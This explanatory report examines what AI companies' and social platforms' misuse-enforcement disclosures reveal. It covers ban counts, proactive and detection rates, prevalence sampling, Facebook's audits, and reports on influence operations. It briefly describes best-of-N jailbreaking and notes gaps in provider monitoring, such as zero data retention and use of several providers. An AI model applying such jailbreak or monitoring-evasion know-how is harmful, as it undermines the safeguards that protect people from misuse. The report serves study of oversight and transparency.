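# What AI developers' misuse enforcement disclosures can and cannot tell outsiders

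## How misuse enforcement is reported and what each number measures

Misuse of an AI system means using it for purposes its provider forbids, such as fraud, hacking or covert propaganda. The larger AI companies search for misuse on their own services, act against the people behind it, and publish some of what they did. Outsiders depend heavily on these reports because they can't see chatbot conversations or sessions in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a terminal) tries out stolen passwords, whereas anyone can see a scam posted on a social network. Social platforms began publishing enforcement figures years before AI companies did, and most of the vocabulary of enforcement reporting comes from those platforms.

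### Rules, detection and bans

A usage policy sets out what a company forbids. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get around the company's safeguards among the uses it may prohibit.

Software does most of the monitoring. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, here roughly "probably a violation" and "probably fine". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company uses Claude models as classifiers, each prompted or trained to watch for a particular kind of harm during a conversation. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also mentions blocklists and user reports. Investigators handle the harder cases. They look for unusual account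 activity, read hacker forums and follow up tips. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside intelligence partners as one source of cases.

When a company decides that a user has broken its rules, it can warn the user, suspend the account temporarily, or ban the user by closing the account permanently. OpenAI lets users appeal all three measures, which means asking the company to review its decision. Some bans are for reasons other than misuse. Anthropic also bans people who open accounts from a location it does not serve or who violate its terms of service, so its ban total can include both hackers and people who only signed up from an unsupported location.

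### From violation to publication

A violation becomes public in six stages: someone commits it, the company can observe it, the company detects it, someone reviews it, the company acts on it, and the company reports it. Some violations are lost at each stage after the first.

Whether a company can observe a violation depends on where the model runs and which records the company keeps. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has released, and run it on their own machines without a provider monitoring its use. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers and so misses misuse that is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of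 a prompt in the hope that one will work. For that reason, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep inputs and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, with exceptions for some organizations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. When attackers do this, each provider may have records of only part of the activity.

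Observable misuse can still go undetected. Anthropic's classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or penalizing harmless customers. A setting that penalizes fewer harmless customers will usually miss more misuse. Some violations look harmless when each message is viewed alone, so to catch them Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together.

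A flag marks only a suspected violation. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged conversation in context and may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for closer investigation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a scheme under which some business customers will review flags themselves. Automated flags will go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic's figures may therefore omit violations that a customer's staff confirm and handle internally.

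A count of banned accounts also leaves out cases where the company intervenes but keeps the account open. If a classifier suspects that a user wants malware, for example, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, or stop the answer altogether.

Outsiders can count an incident only if someone publishes it, and the resulting figures depend on who does. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents, including accidents and researchers' demonstrations as well as misuse. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raised that share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate any failure rate from the collection.

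One case went through five of the stages but did not become public for eight months. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user for possible furtherance of violence, and the company banned the account, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to act on the user's posts. The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered referring the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but judged that the activity did not meet its threshold. In February 2026, police allege, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The ban became public after the attack, when the Journal reported it. In a half-yearly total, the case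 would have appeared as one ban, with nothing to distinguish it from a ban for spam.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Transparency reports are the most regular publication and give totals for a fixed period, usually six months. Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, along with the numbers of appeals and successful appeals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* covers the same six months but counts other things: 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content, 28 emergency requests, and reports of child sexual abuse material. It gives no total for banned accounts, so readers cannot use these pages to compare the two companies' bans.

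A threat report describes cases of misuse that a company investigated and stopped. It can explain an attacker's methods in detail, and it may include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a malicious domain, that others can use to check whether the same attacker reached them. The company chooses which cases to include, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how much misuse there was.

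Some reports are required by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes online services report on their content moderation using a common template. The template makes companies easier to compare, but coverage (the products, customers and activity that a report includes) can be narrow. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and includes only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. Anthropic says in it that the format does not always suit a service like its own.

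Lastly, a company may issue a notice about a single incident. Anthropic did so for what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and in January 2026 it listed that notice on the same page as its totals, its broader threat reports and its EU filing. OpenAI's statement on Tumbler Ridge is another example. The timing of such notices depends on events and sometimes on journalists.

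Readers want different things from these disclosures. Policymakers want to know whether companies' own safeguards are enough or legislation is needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that disclosure often needs separate verification to produce accountability. Security staff at banks, hospitals or other platforms want traces of misuse that they can search for in their own networks. Users want to know how often companies ban people by mistake and whether an appeal is worthwhile.

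Disclosures are least informative for researchers, who want to know how common misuse is and whether it is growing. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that 10 of 14 developers had disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, and only 8 had disclosed whether users could appeal. Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 items, including whether they disclose misuse incidents and how often they enforce their usage policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the items in between. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organizations and concluded that providers report child sexual abuse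 material but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

### The basic metrics

Prevalence is one of four quantities that recur in enforcement reports and in arguments about them:

- Enforcement count = the number of enforcement actions in a period
- Proactive rate = violations the company found and acted on before anyone reported them ÷ all violations it acted on
- Detection rate = violations the company found, by any route ÷ all violations that occurred
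- Prevalence = activity that violates the rules, caught or not ÷ all activity

Suppose an AI company hosts 1,000,000 sessions in a month and 1,000 of them break its rules. The company's own systems find 50. Users report 2 more, and the company acts on all 52. Its enforcement count is 52, and its proactive rate is 50 ÷ 52, or 96%. Its detection rate is 52 ÷ 1,000, or 5.2%. Prevalence is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The company could truthfully report a 96% proactive rate even though it missed 948 of the 1,000 violations.

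The problem with the proactive rate is that its denominator contains only violations that somebody caught. If the two users had not complained, the proactive rate would have risen to 100% and the detection rate would have fallen to 5.0%. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes this metric and warns in *Proactive rate* that it leaves out whatever the company failed to detect. On an AI service, the rate will probably be high whether detection is good or bad, because few people are in a position to complain. A fraudster who gets phishing emails from a model has no reason to report it, and his victims seldom know which model wrote them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, make a similar point about the image-sharing platform Pinterest, where some users do not report content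 they looked for.

A fifth metric, precision, is easy to confuse with the detection rate. Meta's *Precision* defines it as the share of enforcement actions that were correct. In the example, precision is 100% because all 52 sessions broke the rules. A company can estimate precision by rechecking a sample of the cases it acted on. The detection rate also requires the number of violations that nobody caught. To estimate that number, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) suggests adopting the platforms' practice of reviewing a random sample of all activity.

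Prevalence also depends on the unit. Facebook (2019) weights it by views, reasoning that a post does harm when people see it, and Dobi and colleagues likewise divide views of violating content by all views. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network does harm even if nobody sees it, so AI companies have to count something else, such as requests, sessions or accounts. The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose the million sessions came from 100,000 accounts. The 1,000 violating sessions put prevalence at 0.1% by session, but prevalence by account would be 0.01% if ten accounts ran all of them and 1% if 1,000 accounts ran one each.

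Enforcement counts are the figures that companies publish most readily, and a reader naturally wants to know what it means when one goes up. Suppose that the company in the example reports 104 actions the next month, twice as many as before. At least four different histories would produce that number:

| What changed | Sessions | Violations | Enforcement count | Detection rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
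| Nothing (first month) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| More misuse | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 104 | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 104 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| A stricter rule | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 104 | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| More customers | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 104 | 5.2% | 0.1% |

If user reports also double, from 2 to 4, the proactive rate is 96% in every row, so it can't distinguish the cases. The detection rate and prevalence distinguish most of them, but the rows for more misuse and a stricter rule are identical. In the stricter-rule case, users behaved as they had the month before, but the company counted as misuse 1,000 sessions that it would previously have allowed. To distinguish these two cases, an outsider would need a dated record of rule changes or a second prevalence figure calculated under the old rules.

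A count can also jump because one person or group was prolific and easy to catch. Meta's *Content actioned* describes spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. When Meta removes them all, the count rises by 10 million, even though Meta's detection has not improved. Similarly, an AI company that closes ten thousand throwaway accounts belonging to a single fraud ring adds ten thousand to its total.

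## Facebook's enforcement numbers and the audit of them

Facebook has published its Community Standards Enforcement Report since May 2018, so it has a much longer run of figures than any AI company. The Community Standards are its rules on what people may post. The first edition covered six kinds of violation. By late 2021 the report covered 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, with up to five metrics for each. Over that period the company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, added metrics and defended them against critics. It also invited two groups of outsiders to examine them. A leak of internal documents let readers compare some of the published figures with the company's private estimates.

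### Two billion fake accounts

In May 2019 Guy Rosen (2019), Facebook's vice-president for integrity, reported in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* that Facebook had disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the first quarter of 2019. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told the media that Facebook was taking down more fake accounts than ever. The journalist Craig Silverman (2019) pointed out in *Facebook Removed 2 Billion Fake Accounts* that Facebook's estimate of the share of its active accounts that were fake had also risen, from 3% to 4% six months before to 5%.

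On the day of the report, Facebook also published *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, in which Alex Schultz (2019), its vice-president of analytics, conceded that reporting fake accounts "may be a bad way to look at things". His reasons concern when Facebook stops an account. It blocks some attempts before an account exists, for instance by refusing all traffic from a range of internet addresses. It can't count these because it never learns how many accounts the attacker would have made, but Schultz estimates there are millions a day. Facebook disables most of the accounts that get through sign-up within minutes. A few behave normally for a while, until software or a user detects a problem.

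The published count includes every fake account that Facebook disables after sign-up, no matter how long it lasted. The 5% estimate includes only accounts that were active during the month. A spammer who opens a million accounts from one address therefore adds a million to the count but nothing to the estimate, and users never encounter those accounts. According to Schultz, crude attacks like this drove the rise in both quarters. Facebook could thus cut its count by hundreds of millions by blocking the same spammers a few minutes sooner.

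Later figures support him. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) gives 1.7 billion disabled fake accounts for the last quarter of 2021, almost half a billion below the 2019 peak, yet fake accounts still made up an estimated 5% of active accounts. That estimate is imperfect because it includes harmless mistakes, such as a personal profile for a pet. But it measures what is on the site, while the number of disabled accounts mostly reflects how clumsy the attackers were that quarter. An AI company's ban total is open to the same doubt unless the company says how many of the accounts it closed had ever used the model.

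### The hate speech that Facebook found first

Of the hate speech Facebook removed in the last quarter of 2017, the first period it reported on, its own systems found 23.6% before users reported it, according to Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). This share, called the proactive rate, reached 65% in early 2019 and passed 97% in 2021.

Many people mistook the number for a detection rate. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, the writer Erin Kissane collects examples from the 2020 press, including a statement in Ars Technica that algorithms catch about 95% of the hate speech on Facebook before anyone can report it.

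In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave many internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to journalists. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a partial reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes two estimates from the documents. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the posts Facebook's software deleted accounted for only 2% of hate speech views. He doubted that the company could get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team estimated 3% to 5% for hate speech, and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

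It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. The Journal's version concerns views and covers only the work of automated systems. Kissane quotes the memos from a letter that Haugen's lawyers sent to the Commission, in which the 2021 team writes of "deleting less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted to Facebook". The team calls even that figure optimistic, because more rigorous attempts had come out closer to 3%. The 2% memo, in her excerpt, refers to hate speech "on the platform" and doesn't mention views. A few popular posts can collect most of the views, so the share of posts and the share of views may differ widely. Still, all the global estimates are in the low single digits, and an internal study of Afghanistan put the share of hate speech acted on there at 0.23%. Kissane fairly warns that Haugen's side disclosed the excerpts because they contradicted public statements,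 and that any internal dissent from them is missing.

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) replied for the company. He denied that it had misrepresented its progress and argued that removals were the wrong measure. When software flags a post as possible hate speech but the evidence is too weak to justify deleting it, Facebook can show the post to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from. Deleting posts on weaker evidence would also remove some that describe or condemn hate speech. Rosen wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, which was 0.05% of views, down by almost half over three quarters.

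The two sides were using different denominators, and all of their figures can be true together:

| Figure | Share of what? | Value in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Hate speech that Facebook removed | Over 97% found before a user reported it |
| Leaked estimate | All hate speech on Facebook, by posts or by views | 3–5% removed |
| Prevalence | All views of any content | About 0.05% were views of hate speech |

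Rosen's preferred metric, prevalence, measures how much hate speech users see, while the leaked estimates were about how much of it the company catches. A site whose users post little hate speech and whose moderators miss nearly all of it can have the same prevalence as a site with a great deal of hate speech and strict moderation. Rosen's figure therefore doesn't contradict the leaked estimates, and he offered no competing number for how much the company catches.

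The proactive rate can also rise while enforcement gets worse, because fewer user complaints push it up even if the software finds nothing new. According to the Fox Business reprint, around 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful than it was.

The way Meta counts posts on reported Pages also raises the proactive rate. If someone reports a Facebook Page and the reviewer finds a violating post on it, Meta counts that post as proactively found unless a user had reported the post itself. The same 2022 document describes the proactive rate as an indicator of how effectively the company detected violations, although Rosen had explained seven months earlier why it can't be one.

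### What a sample of views leaves out

To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views, counting one view each time a user sees a piece of content. A post seen by a million people is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once. Some samples are simply random. Others are stratified, with Meta dividing the views into groups and sampling each group separately. The design matters because violations are so rare. At a prevalence of 0.03%, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about three violating views.

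At least two people label every sampled item against the rules, and a third decides when they disagree. Meta then publishes the estimate as a range, such as 0.02% to 0.03% for hate speech on Facebook at the end of 2021. For the rarest violations, including terrorist propaganda and drug sales, it gives only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%". YouTube similarly samples views to estimate its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube's headline figure covers its rules together, while Meta reports each policy area separately, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

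A small percentage can still be a large number of views. In November 2020, Facebook first published a prevalence of 10 to 11 hateful views in every 10,000. The Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights group, calculated that this meant up to 10 billion views of hate speech a week (Fortune, 2020). The League also objected that Facebook's algorithms can steer more hate towards people who already look for it, which an average over all views can't show. Five hateful views in 10,000 could mean that everyone sees hate speech occasionally, or that a small minority see it constantly and most people never do. Facebook replied that nobody should use the metric to make assumptions about the average user's experience. This is true, but it limits the metric's usefulness.

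The numbers also don't measure severity. A view of a crude insult counts the same as a view of a call to murder if both break the hate speech policy.

Meta also took the sample only from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that produce more than 90% of views, and from multiple languages but not all of them. It doesn't name the parts it left out, so an outsider can't tell whether private groups or messages are among them. The language gap is worrying because Facebook's detection was also uneven across languages. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that Facebook had no bank of hate speech terms for Afghanistan and so could not build filters for the worst violations there. If the sample also includes little content from such places, a global average will barely reflect what happens there.

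### The Yale group and the accountants

Facebook twice asked outsiders to look at the metrics. The first group was the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics chartered by Facebook and chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, which published its report in May 2019. Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they began, so that their pay could not depend on their conclusions, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019).

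The group asked whether Facebook identified violations accurately, whether the published metrics were the most informative ones, and what else the public needed to know. Facebook gave it confidential descriptions of how the company samples and labels content, more detailed breakdowns of the counts, and access to the engineers. It did not give the group user data, and the group did not audit the data behind the metrics. Within those limits, the answers were favourable. Radha Iyengar Plumb, Facebook's head of product policy research, reported in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) that the group found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence with the way police forces measure crime. The group judged Facebook's system for checking its reviewers well designed, "if executed as described", but could not confirm that it was.

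The audit's 15 recommendations are more useful than its verdict. Several would have had Facebook provide information that answered the complaints above: prevalence for subgroups of users, some allowance for severity, and an account of how rule changes affect the numbers. In its response, Facebook (2019) agreed with some of these and said others would be difficult. For example, its stratified samples might not allow it to break prevalence down by subgroup. It rejected a proposal to check reviewers' judgments against users' reading of the rules, because its research suggested that users often don't know the rules.

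The most consequential request was for Facebook to report prevalence as a share of posts as well as views. With an estimate of how many violating posts exist, Facebook could also have met the recommendation to report its detection rate, the proportion of all violating content that it acted on.

Facebook and the group considered deriving the number of posts from the existing samples of views. The method was the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which corrects for the fact that some items are likelier to enter a sample than others. In this case it comes to

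estimated violating posts = (V ÷ n) × the sum of 1 ÷ vᵢ over the violating views in the sample,

where V is the number of views on the whole site, n is the number of views sampled, and vᵢ is the number of views that the post in question received. Suppose there are a billion views and the sample has 10,000, so that V ÷ n is 100,000. A violating post with a million views adds 0.1 to the estimate. A violating post with ten views adds 10,000. The answer then depends on whether one or two obscure posts happened to land in the sample. The method also misses posts that Facebook removed before anyone could see them. The group accepted these objections, and Facebook concluded that a sound figure would need a separate labelling effort, which it did not regard as a priority.

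The statistical objection is a good one, but the senior engineer wrote the note estimating about 2% in the middle of the same year, so Facebook's staff could produce a rough version of the number for their own use. The public would have learned more from a rough estimate with a wide margin of error than it did from the proactive rate.

The second check was an audit. Facebook's *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (2020) names the accounting firm EY as its choice. The audit was voluntary, unlike those that EU law now requires of the largest platforms. EY signed its opinion on May 6, 2022. It covered the metrics for October to December 2021 and the internal controls behind them, meaning the company's procedures for preventing and catching errors in the figures. Vishwanath Sarang, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Meta's account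 of the exercise, says that EY inspected evidence, recalculated figures and had access to dozens of employees. These are some of the Facebook figures it examined:

| Policy area | Prevalence | Content acted on | Proactive rate | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 799,400 | 363,900 |
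| Spam | Not published | 1.2 billion | 99.6% | 21,600 | 54.1 million |
| Fake accounts | 5% of monthly active accounts | 1.7 billion | 99.9% | Not published | Not published |

EY concluded that the controls were suitably designed and that the figures were fairly stated "in all material respects", based on the specified criteria. Accountants use "assurance" to mean an independent opinion that reported figures meet defined criteria, and Meta had defined the metrics here. EY expressly gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how Meta identified, labelled and acted on violations. It also gave no opinion on the appendix explaining how Meta samples and labels views. It warned that other acceptable ways of measuring could produce materially different results.

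Meta counts photos differently on Facebook and Instagram. Removing a post with four photos counts as five pieces of content on Facebook, one for the post and one for each photo, but as only one on Instagram. An auditor can confirm that both totals follow Meta's definitions, but a reader who compares the two services will still be misled. The spam figures can also mislead. Rosen explained in 2019 that Meta sometimes restores posts in bulk without any appeal, when it learns that a link it had treated as malicious is harmless. Without that explanation, the spam figures look like an error, because Meta restored about 2,500 times as many pieces of spam as users appealed.

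Labels are a more serious problem than definitions. If reviewers fail to recognize half of the hateful posts in their sample, measured prevalence will be half of what it should be. An accountant who recalculates it from the same labels will get the same wrong answer and can truthfully sign the opinion. Only someone independent who reviews the posts again can catch the mistake. The Yale group assessed the definitions without the underlying data, and EY checked the calculations but did not judge the labels. Neither relabelled a sample, so the public still had to rely on Meta for the accuracy of the labelling, the step on which prevalence depends most.

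### After the rules changed in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would search proactively mainly for illegal and severe violations. For lesser ones, it would rely more on user reports and require higher confidence before its software removed anything. Meta gave mistaken removals as the reason, estimating that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that the amount of content acted on then fell in a range of policy areas. The proactive rate also fell, as a direct result of relying more on user reports. Meta also said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. By the next quarter, the reduction exceeded 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

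Fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean better judgment. The digital rights group SMEX objected that a company that looks for fewer violations will naturally make fewer errors. If it removes half as much content with the same accuracy, it makes half as many mistakes. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the amount of harmful content Meta removed automatically fell by half.

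Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better guide because it doesn't shrink just because there are fewer removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The Yale group's first recommendation, six and a half years earlier, had been to publish accuracy rates. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. These figures suggest a real improvement on the one or two errors in ten of December 2024, but a much smaller one than 75%, although the 75% refers only to the United States.

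Prevalence should show what the looser enforcement cost. Meta's summaries say that it stayed consistent in most areas, and the exceptions are hard to interpret. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest case:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
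| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better training and workflows for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

For the second quarter of 2025, which the table omits, Meta reported another increase and attributed it to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. Measured prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months. Part of the rise came from the new policy and part from world events. Another part may reflect only a change in measurement, because better-trained reviewers recognized violations that earlier reviewers had missed. Meta doesn't say how much each contributed. It could have found out by having the newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from 2024.

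The problem predates the policy change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed a rise in the same category to more accurate labelling. The problem may also continue, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would begin using AI tools to measure prevalence and that the effects would appear in its next reports.

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study of the change's effects on comments aimed at American lawmakers. According to Ynetnews, the group counted more than 30,000 hateful comments after the change, up from 6,900, and 39,900 bullying or harassing comments, up from 15,700. In a statement reported by The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

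Both may be right, because abuse of a few hundred politicians could quadruple without moving a platform-wide average. If a thousand people saw each of the 23,000 or so additional hateful comments, that would make 23 million views, a tiny number beside the 10 billion a week that the Anti-Defamation League calculated in 2020. The Center's figures also have a weakness, since a raw count of abusive comments rises when lawmakers' posts attract more comments overall. Prevalence broken down by subgroup, which the Yale group had asked for in 2019, would test the Center's claim better than either number.

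## Platform reports on covert influence networks and the data released with them

Facebook's enforcement totals don't show who broke the rules or how. For covert propaganda, Facebook and Twitter developed separate reports that each describe one network of fake accounts and often name the people behind it. AI companies' threat reports closely resemble these.

Platforms began making these disclosures in response to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) describes the early disclosures as improvised. In April 2017 Facebook's security team published a white paper in which it declined to name the culprit, saying only that the company's data did not contradict the US government's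 finding against Russia. That September, as Congress pressed for more, Facebook published the number of accounts involved and how much they had spent on advertising. Twitter, Google and others followed, and by the end of 2018 several companies were making such disclosures under standing policies.

### What the companies released

In July 2018 Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of accounts or Pages that work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. The rule concerns that deception, so a network can break it even if everything it posts is true.

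A typical entry is a single paragraph that gives the network's origin and targets, the number of accounts, Pages and Groups removed, and how the investigation began. It also names who was responsible if Facebook was confident enough. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network of 595 Facebook accounts, 21 Pages, four Groups and 86 Instagram accounts that came mainly from China and targeted readers in the United States, Britain, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet. The company began investigating after outsiders reported on a single fake account at the centre of the operation. It traced the network to people including employees of Sichuan Silence, a Chinese information security firm.

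Twitter released the posts themselves in an archive that anyone could download. The archive opened in October 2018 with 3,841 accounts affiliated with the Internet Research Agency and 770 that may have originated in Iran. Twitter said these accounts had produced more than 10 million tweets, the earliest from 2009. According to the company, now called X, it had published 37 datasets from 17 countries by early 2022, with more than 200 million posts. The archive left out posts already deleted and covered only operations that Twitter could reliably attribute to a government or someone linked to one. Facebook's reports also included private and domestic operators but gave much less data on each.

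### What outsiders could check

Facebook relied on selected partners, sometimes letting research groups such as Graphika, a company that maps online networks, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examine Pages before it removed them. The groups then published their own analyses. By late 2021, Facebook had shared information on more than 150 networks and put about 100 of them in an archive for a small group of researchers, built with CrowdTangle, its tool for studying public posts. Twitter also gave some groups early access. Neither company explained how it chose these groups, but researchers who weren't chosen could still download Twitter's public files.

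The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the chosen groups, published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. Its former research manager Renée DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that outsiders could study whom the accounts impersonated, what they promoted and whether anyone responded, and could follow an operation onto other platforms. They could not see the IP addresses, login patterns and device records that linked the accounts to a country. DiResta is defending her own former work, but she gives a good example of its value. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333, or 84%, received no likes.

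Open data also let researchers look for things that Twitter had not reported. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, studied 23 operations from the archive, with 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets. They counted how often accounts run by one state retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to accounts run by another. They found such contacts among thirteen states and concluded that the states were deliberately working together. The evidence for this was thin, because the contacts in their table add up to only about 36,000, or 0.03% of the tweets, and they assumed from the outset that every contact between two states' accounts was coordinated.

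Testing that assumption requires a comparison with ordinary users, whom Twitter's releases did not include. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) added that comparison for 26 campaigns, with more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts that had discussed similar topics at the same time. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) asked whether state-run accounts from different countries interacted with or resembled one another more than ordinary accounts did. Their 197 tests covered retweets, replies, shared links, similar wording and other traces, and found no statistically significant coordination between any two states. Their comparison data covered only some of the operations, so the tests don't rule out all cooperation. But the results cast serious doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion, and other academics could discover this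 without asking Twitter for anything.

Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) later produced firmer results in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*. They looked for shared tools across 43 operations using the name of the posting app, which the archive recorded for each tweet. They set aside very popular and very obscure apps, which left 496 apps, 8,597 accounts and 21 million tweets. They then linked apps that had similar names or shared many of the same accounts.

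In one cluster, 12 Internet Research Agency accounts used five apps only to retweet. They retweeted both real newspapers and fake local ones, including one supposedly from Seattle. Hourly activity on four of the apps rose and fell together, which strongly suggests a single operator. Another cluster belonged to a family of web games. When Pote and colleagues connected a test account to one of the games, the game used it to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without telling the user.

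Their most striking claim has weaker support. They found 48 apps named "erased" followed by a number, used by 1,453 accounts in 12 campaigns, and inferred that different governments' operators had rented the same posting service. They couldn't confirm this because the apps no longer exist. "Erased" may instead have been Twitter's own label for deleted apps, in which case the shared name wouldn't link the campaigns. One of the numbered apps appears in ten campaigns, but a popular public tool could also appear in that many. Someone with Twitter's internal records could probably settle the question quickly.

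### Selection, attribution and size

The companies decided which cases outsiders saw. By August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3, according to François and douek, but each company used its own definition. Facebook reported a network linked to Turning Point USA, an American conservative group, but Twitter left it out of its archive because no state was involved. Spamouflage, a large China-based operation named for its spam-like methods, appeared in Google's and Twitter's disclosures but not in Facebook's.

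A company could also remove the same accounts as spam, in which case they would be counted only as part of a large total. François and douek worry that this gives companies a reason to choose the label that suits them, calling a network spam to avoid scrutiny or an influence operation to look vigilant. Tips from governments skew the selection of networks further. France sent Facebook evidence of a Russian campaign in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own covert campaign there.

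Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) counts 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since public reporting began. These figures may reflect where Meta's investigators looked as well as which countries run the most operations.

Attribution was harder to check than behaviour. In 2019, after an independent researcher pointed out an inconsistency, Twitter admitted that it had wrongly connected 228 accounts to Russia and said it could more confidently associate them with Venezuela. Outsiders could catch some mistakes from the published data, but they couldn't reproduce the attribution without the underlying technical records.

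Readers also took the size of a takedown as a measure of its influence. A 2023 headline, on Nextgov's *Meta report spotlights ‘largest known’ foreign influence effort across social media platforms* (2023), shows how easily size becomes the news. Four networks from Meta's August 2026 report, which mostly covers the first half of that year, show how poor a guide it is:

| Origin | Main targets | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
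|---|---|---|---|---|
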